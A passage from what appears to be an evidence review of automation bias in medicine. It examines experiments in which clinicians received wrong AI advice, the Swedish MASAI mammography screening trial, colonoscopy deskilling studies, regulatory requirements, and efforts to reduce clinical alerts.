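errors = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − nurse's accuracy)

Suppose the AI is 95% accurate and a nurse working alone is 85% accurate. If she follows the AI in 80 of 100 cases and her own judgment in the other 20, she would be expected to make seven errors, four from following the AI and three of her own. If she always followed the AI, she would be expected to make five. Relying more on her own judgment makes her less accurate here because the calculation assumes she is no more likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong than when it is right. Checking the AI's advice helps only if it leads people to overrule the AI in the right cases. Clinical officers at Penda rejected unsafe advice almost twice as often as safe advice.

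The participants in these experiments were not clinicians. Experiments that plant wrong advice for clinicians are closer to practice, but their miss rates are not directly comparable with those in the table above. *Augmentation or erosion* makes this point about a study of radiologists in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Radiologists who see that many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would with an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases. A more direct test would be to randomly assign clinicians to versions of the same AI with different error rates for several months, then compare the share of errors they caught and the number that reached patients.

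## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong advice by giving clinicians cases with known answers and choosing when the AI is wrong. Lyell and colleagues did this with ordinary prescribing alerts, comparing correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. Other researchers have since applied the design to AI that reads scans or suggests diagnoses, though some leave out the cases with no advice.

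The measured harm from wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly on their own, 80% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 15 percentage points lower than with no advice and 35 points lower than with correct advice. Only the 15 points are harm, since the other 20 are the benefit of correct advice. Some of the best-known experiments report only the comparison with correct advice.

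### Mammograms with the wrong category

An early and striking result came from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a category for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

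| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study cannot show how many they would have rated correctly without one.

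Radiologists can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included far more AI errors than would occur in a screening clinic, but it compared the same readers with and without AI.

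The same review cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so experiments with wrong AI advice may show how doctors respond to advice in general.

### Flawed advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

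Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points (confidence interval 8 to 20). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points, twice the average drop. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among physicians who read the recommendations may have been larger.

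The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect a benefit that the second group missed rather than harm from the wrong advice. The course did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but without an untrained group, the trial could not show whether it made them less vulnerable.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a simulation in Spain in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them, which allowed a comparison of diagnoses made with and without its advice. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8%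 where they could not.

The 17-point gap could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.89 to 5.19) includes 1. The 38.8% figure is more useful because it is the rate at which doctors made the AI's mistake without seeing its suggestion. The assistant improved accuracy overall, with doctors listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, but they had no reference sources in either condition. The company that makes the assistant was involved in the study.

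### Correct estimates that pathologists abandoned

Other experiments record each clinician's own answer first, then count how often clinicians switch from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with predictions from a working AI model. About half of these predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors that the researchers had not planted.

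A common form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of their 560 assessments with the AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assessments made with the AI. The share of correct estimates that experts abandoned because of the AI and the share of its wrong predictions that they accepted would both be higher, because those shares leave out assessments in which this kind of error could not occur.

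The harmful switches outnumbered the helpful ones, but the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. When they had no time limit, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with the AI. Both can happen because a small change across the 25% threshold can make a correct answer wrong, while a large improvement elsewhere may not cross it.

Few of the experts had to accept the AI's figure completely for this to happen. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice, which in the simplest case is:

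weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5 because the estimate moved halfway to the prediction. If the true figure is 20%, that shift puts the answer on the wrong side of the threshold. The average weight in the study was 0.51, calculated with a version of the formula that keeps every value between 0 and 1.

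Half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The experts gave the AI more weight under this limit (0.54 instead of 0.48), but harmful switches were equally common, at 19 of 280 assessments both with and without it. More experienced experts gave the AI less weight.

Nobody in the study repeated the task without AI. People often give different answers when they estimate from the same image twice, so some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI advice.

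### Explanations and citations

In a randomized study in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians are better at noticing an AI's mistakes when they can see why it reached its answer. The study used AI models with a systematic bias. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

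Visual explanations usually highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, but a clinician still has to decide what those parts mean. These explanations add little even when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were correct 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a visual explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

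The format of an LLM's explanations may affect diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. They did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| Output | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
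|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| A list of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

*Ranges show results for wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations.*

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognize errors, but the last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis far less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. A safer conclusion is that the lists did harm, perhaps because five named options look complete and discourage doctors from considering others.

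GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would help radiologists who simply followed it. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. This analysis left out many of the cases where AI could make a difference, so it does not rule out a benefit.

Citations seem a useful safeguard against wrong AI advice, because a doctor can check the answer against a source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer.

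Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which exactly one of the physician and the AI was right at first:

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

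Physicians resisted nearly all the wrong AI answers that no citation seemed to support, but gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the AI. The citations therefore helped physicians reject unsupported errors, but made errors that they seemed to support more persuasive.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have viewed its sources more favorably, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The most reliable test would be to give some physicians a wrong answer with a plausible citation and others the same answer without one.

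These physicians also rejected good advice. Across all columns, they rejected the AI's correct answer in 61 of 171 cases and abandoned their own correct answer in 17 of 48. Both rates are about 35%, but the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by trusting bad advice. The same was probably true at Penda.

### Withholding advice that may be wrong

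Another possible remedy, which computer scientists call selective prediction, is for the AI to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. They have often evaluated it by assuming that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

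The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none of them. The AI gave a separate score for each disease, and each disease had its own standard treatment.

Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six contained at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced the potentially harmful ones with the message "the model defers to you." The results cover only the decisions affected by these predictions:

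| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions returned overtreatment to its usual level but did not reduce undertreatment. Clinicians missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. Undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure, since a patient with untreated pneumonia can deteriorate quickly.

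Clinicians in the second group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue. Some may still have taken the lack of a score to mean that the disease was absent, and they may also have focused on the diseases that the AI did score. The undertreatment was concentrated among the 181 clinicians who had not used a clinical decision support tool before. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had used one, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

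A real system would probably do worse. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the software hid every wrong prediction and few correct ones. A hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and clinicians would see some that were wrong but made with high confidence.

A more cautious approach keeps the advice visible and adds a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating averaged from three other LLMs. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points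 higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial shows that doctors can use a warning when another model recognizes the error. Researchers inserted these errors into otherwise good recommendations, which may have made them easy for other LLMs to detect. LLMs may share some of the mistakes they make on their own, so a second model could miss them, and a wrong recommendation with a green light could be more persuasive than one with no light.

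### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Clinicians could also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This gives them a chance to notice a disagreement, instead of starting from the AI's suggestion and looking for evidence to support it.

Doctors who answer before seeing AI advice will still change their minds. In Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions before and after getting help from GPT-4. Half saw a white male patient and half a Black female patient. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. The dermatology physicians and pathologists also gave their own answers first but still abandoned some correct ones.

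Testing whether it helps clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's advice requires comparing both orders. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. In both groups, a customized version of GPT-4 then compared the physician's analysis with the AI's and criticized each diagnosis.

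Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's output, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two groups was not significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most. Answering first therefore had no measurable advantage and may have been worse for those decisions.

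This result applies to an AI that usually did better than the physicians, scoring close to 90% alone. Starting from the answer of such an AI would help more often than it hurt. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial cannot show which order offers more protection when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and raised it in 36%.

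The trial also found a problem with using AI as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3% when the AI answered first. The AI seems to have copied the physicians' ideas, which a physician could easily mistake for independent confirmation. Software can avoid this by having the AI produce its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding that analysis until the physician has answered.

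Even an independent second opinion from an AI cannot reveal a mistake that the physician and the AI both make. In Goh and colleagues' chest pain study, 62% of physicians first chose an urgent stress test instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department during the study, but a later version sometimes recommended the stress test. Physicians who had chosen the stress test would then have received advice that matched their mistake.

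### What the results mean for practice

To measure the effect of AI errors, an experiment has to include enough of them. In Dratsch's study, the advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, far more than a hospital would accept.

A lower error rate greatly reduces the total harm if clinicians remain equally easy to mislead. Inexperienced mammogram readers were about 60 percentage points less likely to give a correct rating when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. At that rate, 30 wrong suggestions in 100 would lead to about 18 fewer correct ratings, and two would lead to about one fewer. But clinicians may check the AI's suggestions less when it rarely fails, as people did in some of the laboratory studies.

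*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a more accurate system, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 2.3%. The AI's wrong answer replaced a correct diagnosis in 12 observations, while an incorrect diagnosis became correct with AI in 477.

| Study | Correct answers lost when the AI was wrong | As a share of all AI-assisted decisions | As a share of a more relevant group |
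|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 6.8% of 560 | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 35% of the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model* | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | 10% of the 120 observations where the AI was wrong |

The share of all decisions shows how much harm wrong advice did in each study, and it falls when the AI makes fewer errors. The last column better shows how easily clinicians were misled. The lung pathologists seem to have resisted most wrong advice, although their figure would be higher if it excluded cases they had also misdiagnosed without AI. The tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to the AI's accuracy, but nothing in the lung trial suggests that pathologists accept everything from an AI that is rarely wrong.

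As in the simulation with draft messages, no real patient was at risk in the experiments with planted errors. In practice, clinicians can re-examine the patient or order a test that exposes the AI's error, but they have less time and more interruptions than most participants did. The experiments therefore do not show how often wrong advice misleads clinicians at work, but they do show that it can mislead even experienced and AI-trained doctors.

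### What regulators require

US and European regulators recognize automation bias but do not set a limit on it. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they must act urgently. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, but it kept the condition about independent review.

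Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. These requirements do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

The experiments suggest that knowing AI can be wrong and seeing its reasons do not fully protect clinicians from wrong advice. The physicians in Qazi's study had studied how to evaluate AI critically, and those in Chanda's could read the sources behind each answer, yet wrong advice still misled some of them. Regulators could ask developers to test how often the intended users catch the system's errors, and to compare those users' decisions with the decisions of similar clinicians working without the system.

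## AI assistance on every case in breast and bowel screening

Cancer screening is the closest real-world test of advice that is constant and usually reliable. AI can check every mammogram or every moment of a colonoscopy, and some of the cancers that clinicians miss are found later. Unlike EHR alerts, these tools mark images for clinicians who are already looking for what the AI marks, so screening is a better test of overreliance than of fatigue from interruptions.

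Discussions of these tools often confuse three outcomes: how well clinicians do with AI, how often they catch its errors, and how well they do without it once they are used to it. One can improve while another gets worse. Suppose 100 mammograms each show a cancer, and a radiologist working alone would find 71, including about 11 of the 15 that the AI doesn't mark. With the AI, she finds 80 of the 85 it marks but only six of the other 15. (The drop from 11 to six matches the British eye-tracking study described earlier, and the other figures are invented.) Her total rises to 86, although she has become much worse at catching what the AI misses. These figures don't measure how many cancers she would find if the AI were then switched off.

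### What the radiologist sees

The largest test of AI in cancer screening is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The second can see the first one's assessment, although The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* describes the readings as independent.

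In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist, rather than the standard two, read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The score appeared in the work list and beside the images, so radiologists knew it before they started. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, and radiologists switched these marks on after first reading the images. They were also told to recall for more tests any woman in the top 1% of risk, unless the AI was obviously wrong.

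The designers wanted the AI's score to influence the radiologists, discouraging needless recalls when it was low and prompting a closer look when it was high. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) call this a "beneficial bias" in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. But a low score could also lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer that the AI had missed.

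As with the rare-condition model in the first section, the AI's reassurance was far more reliable than its warnings. About 7% of examinations scored 10. Even if these had included every cancer in the AI group, counting those found over the next two years, only 11% of those scores would have been right. By the same count of cancers, a score of 9 or below was right more than 99% of the time.

### Final results of the MASAI trial

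The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round.

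| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

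Interval cancers matter most here because, if radiologists had stopped looking carefully, some of the cancers they missed would have grown and caused symptoms before the next screening round. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that any increase was below 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but not that AI reduces interval cancers.

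This is fairly strong evidence against a large overall loss of vigilance. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. That would be 19 to 28 of the 93 in the standard group. If such oversights had doubled in the AI group and nothing else had changed, interval cancers would have risen by 20% to 30%, which is above the upper limit of the confidence interval.

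Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but it is a less useful guide to vigilance. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been more advanced by the next screening round, and others might never have harmed the patient. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

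### What the trial can show about individual radiologists

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, so a difference in skill between two sets of radiologists cannot explain the result. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. But the trial tested a whole procedure, in which AI advised the first radiologist and usually replaced the second, and it did not measure how carefully the radiologists examined the images.

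Radiologists did not act on every warning, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false positives low. The trial results do not show how many of the roughly 400 rejected warnings were correct.

The low scores are harder to assess. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 87–90% of cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers received a score of 10 from the same version of the software. If the same was true in MASAI, the standard group's radiologists found about 26 to 34 cancers among the roughly 49,000 women who would have scored 9 or below. That is one in 1,400 to 1,900 examinations, compared with one in 200 overall, and the low-prevalence effect should make such rare cancers easier to miss.

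If radiologists in the AI group missed half of these cancers, and all the missed cancers were diagnosed before the next round, there would be 13 to 17 more interval cancers. But about 42 of the standard group's 93 interval cancers would have scored 10, and AI might have helped radiologists find a third of them. The two effects would roughly cancel, so a serious loss of vigilance on low-risk examinations would not be visible in the total.

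The researchers could not check for this by comparing the groups, because the software never analysed the standard group's mammograms. At Penda, the AI did run for the comparison group, in shadow mode. Running the software on the stored Swedish images would show how often radiologists in each group found cancers that it scored low. Even then, a lower rate with AI could be due to the absence of a second radiologist rather than less careful reading by the remaining one.

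Radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40), which can be subtle on a mammogram. This might mean that AI-supported reading misses some of these tumours, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A better AI would not necessarily solve the problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists were already finding at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers.

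MASAI also can't show whether radiologists became worse at reading without AI. If they had, they would have found fewer cancers in the standard group, which would have made AI look better. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives a rough check. Among the last quarter of the women, radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it, compared with 6.1 and 5.1 earlier. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more. The fall without AI is based on only 59 cancers and could easily be due to chance. A proper test would need a measurement from before the radiologists started using AI, as in a study of colonoscopy in Poland.

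### What the endoscopist sees

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI analyses the video live and marks possible polyps on the screen, usually with a box. Some systems also make a sound.

These marks can be tiring too. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that false marks could be exhausting and that some endoscopists found the sound especially disturbing. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, and it does not warn endoscopists that they have left part of the bowel unexposed or are withdrawing the scope too quickly.

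The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it, but many observational studies have found no benefit. AI also leads endoscopists to remove more harmless growths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which adds cost and worry without preventing cancer.

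### Colonoscopies without AI at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists who had become used to AI worked without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a screening trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers looked only at diagnostic colonoscopies, many of them for symptoms or follow-up. They compared about three months before the introduction with three months after it, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the change.

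| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

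Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called the findings of Budzyń and colleagues the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But endoscopists with decades of practice seem unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. They may instead have searched less actively because they had grown used to waiting for the AI to draw a box. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, but their own study did not track where endoscopists looked or how long they spent withdrawing the camera.

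### Objections to the Polish study

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggests that the extra work may be the cause.

Endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic patients, or not at all. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only the diagnostic patients.

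The waiting lists raise a more serious problem, because the additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. A difference in patients could also explain why detection with AI was 25.3%, no better than the old rate without it, although AI usually raises detection in randomized trials. Fewer adenomas among the new patients would lower the rate with or without AI, but so would a general decline in attention, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

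Much of the fall also came from the five women among the endoscopists, whose adenoma detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them examined by the women. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may be why rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest.

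In a reply in the same journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what they find. This would be less worrying than a simple loss of skill, but the Polish study did not measure whether endoscopists got better at anything else.

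Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about lesions that AI is less likely to mark, particularly serrated ones, which are harder to see than ordinary adenomas. Budzyń's team did not count most of these. In their reply, they agree that the loss might be larger for serrated lesions and describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

If the effect is real, randomized trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI could exaggerate the benefit of AI. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% when both figures come from the same three months, but both are lower than the detection rate before AI was introduced.

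### Taking the AI away in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics from 2021 to 2025. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
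| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing AI than before they started using it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjusting for differences between patients. The equivalent figure in the Polish study, 0.70, is outside this range. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies used different measures.

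The results do not necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it did not improve their detection.

The less experienced group's results are harder to interpret because its members were still learning. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first. The practice in between should have improved their detection, which could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so the trial would not have found a drop in detection limited to polyps that small.

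Two other studies are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by Okumura and others that found no decline in detection without AI over three years, though the endoscopists may have improved with practice in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, but they compared only six people. Nobody has yet repeated the Polish comparison with random assignment, for example by giving AI to some endoscopists and not others and then testing both groups without it.

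### Which outcome each study measured

| Study | Performance with AI | Detection of AI's errors | Performance without AI after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | More cancers found, no large rise in interval cancers | Not measured separately | Not measured |
| British eye-tracking study | Measured only on a test set | Worse than without AI | Not measured |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No clear change from before AI | Not measured | Worse on days without AI, while still using it on others |
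| Pedersen and colleagues | Better for the less experienced, no clear change for the experienced | Not measured | No clear change after AI was removed |

The middle column matters most for automation complacency, but its only direct result comes from a test with ten readers. The Polish study's main finding comes from colonoscopies done without AI, so it is not evidence that people overlook AI's mistakes, though it is often cited as such. MASAI's good results with AI do not show that its radiologists could cope if the software failed.

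van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with it switched off. Simulation has an advantage if the AI really helps, since no patient has to go without it. Both measures would help to detect a loss of skill, but a clinician could do well on each and still overlook the cancers that AI misses. To check for that, a screening programme could collect the mammograms of women who had a low AI score and later developed an interval cancer, mix them with normal ones, and ask radiologists to read them without seeing the score. If they found many of the cancers, the original readers had probably relied too much on the AI, or needed the second reader it replaced.

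## Using AI to reduce the number of alerts

Most of the AI systems described so far give clinicians more advice. Hospitals can also use AI to remove alerts, either by hiding those a model predicts clinicians will dismiss or by finding faults in the rules that produce them. If clinicians ignore alerts because too many are poor, this should help. But hospital committees can already remove alerts without AI, so an AI filter is worth having only if it removes more of the useless ones or takes less work.

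### Repairing alerts by hand

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a competition called Clickbusters, in which staff repaired the hospital's alerts. McCoy, Russo and colleagues report in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* that the centre had 419 alerts, which fired about 488,000 times a week. Clinicians accepted them 1.5% of the time.

Each volunteer chose an alert and followed ten steps. These included reading the alert's logic, checking who overrode it and what they wrote when they did, reviewing the medical evidence, and discussing changes with the people affected. Volunteers earned more points for complicated alerts and for those that fired most often, and the winners received a golden computer mouse.

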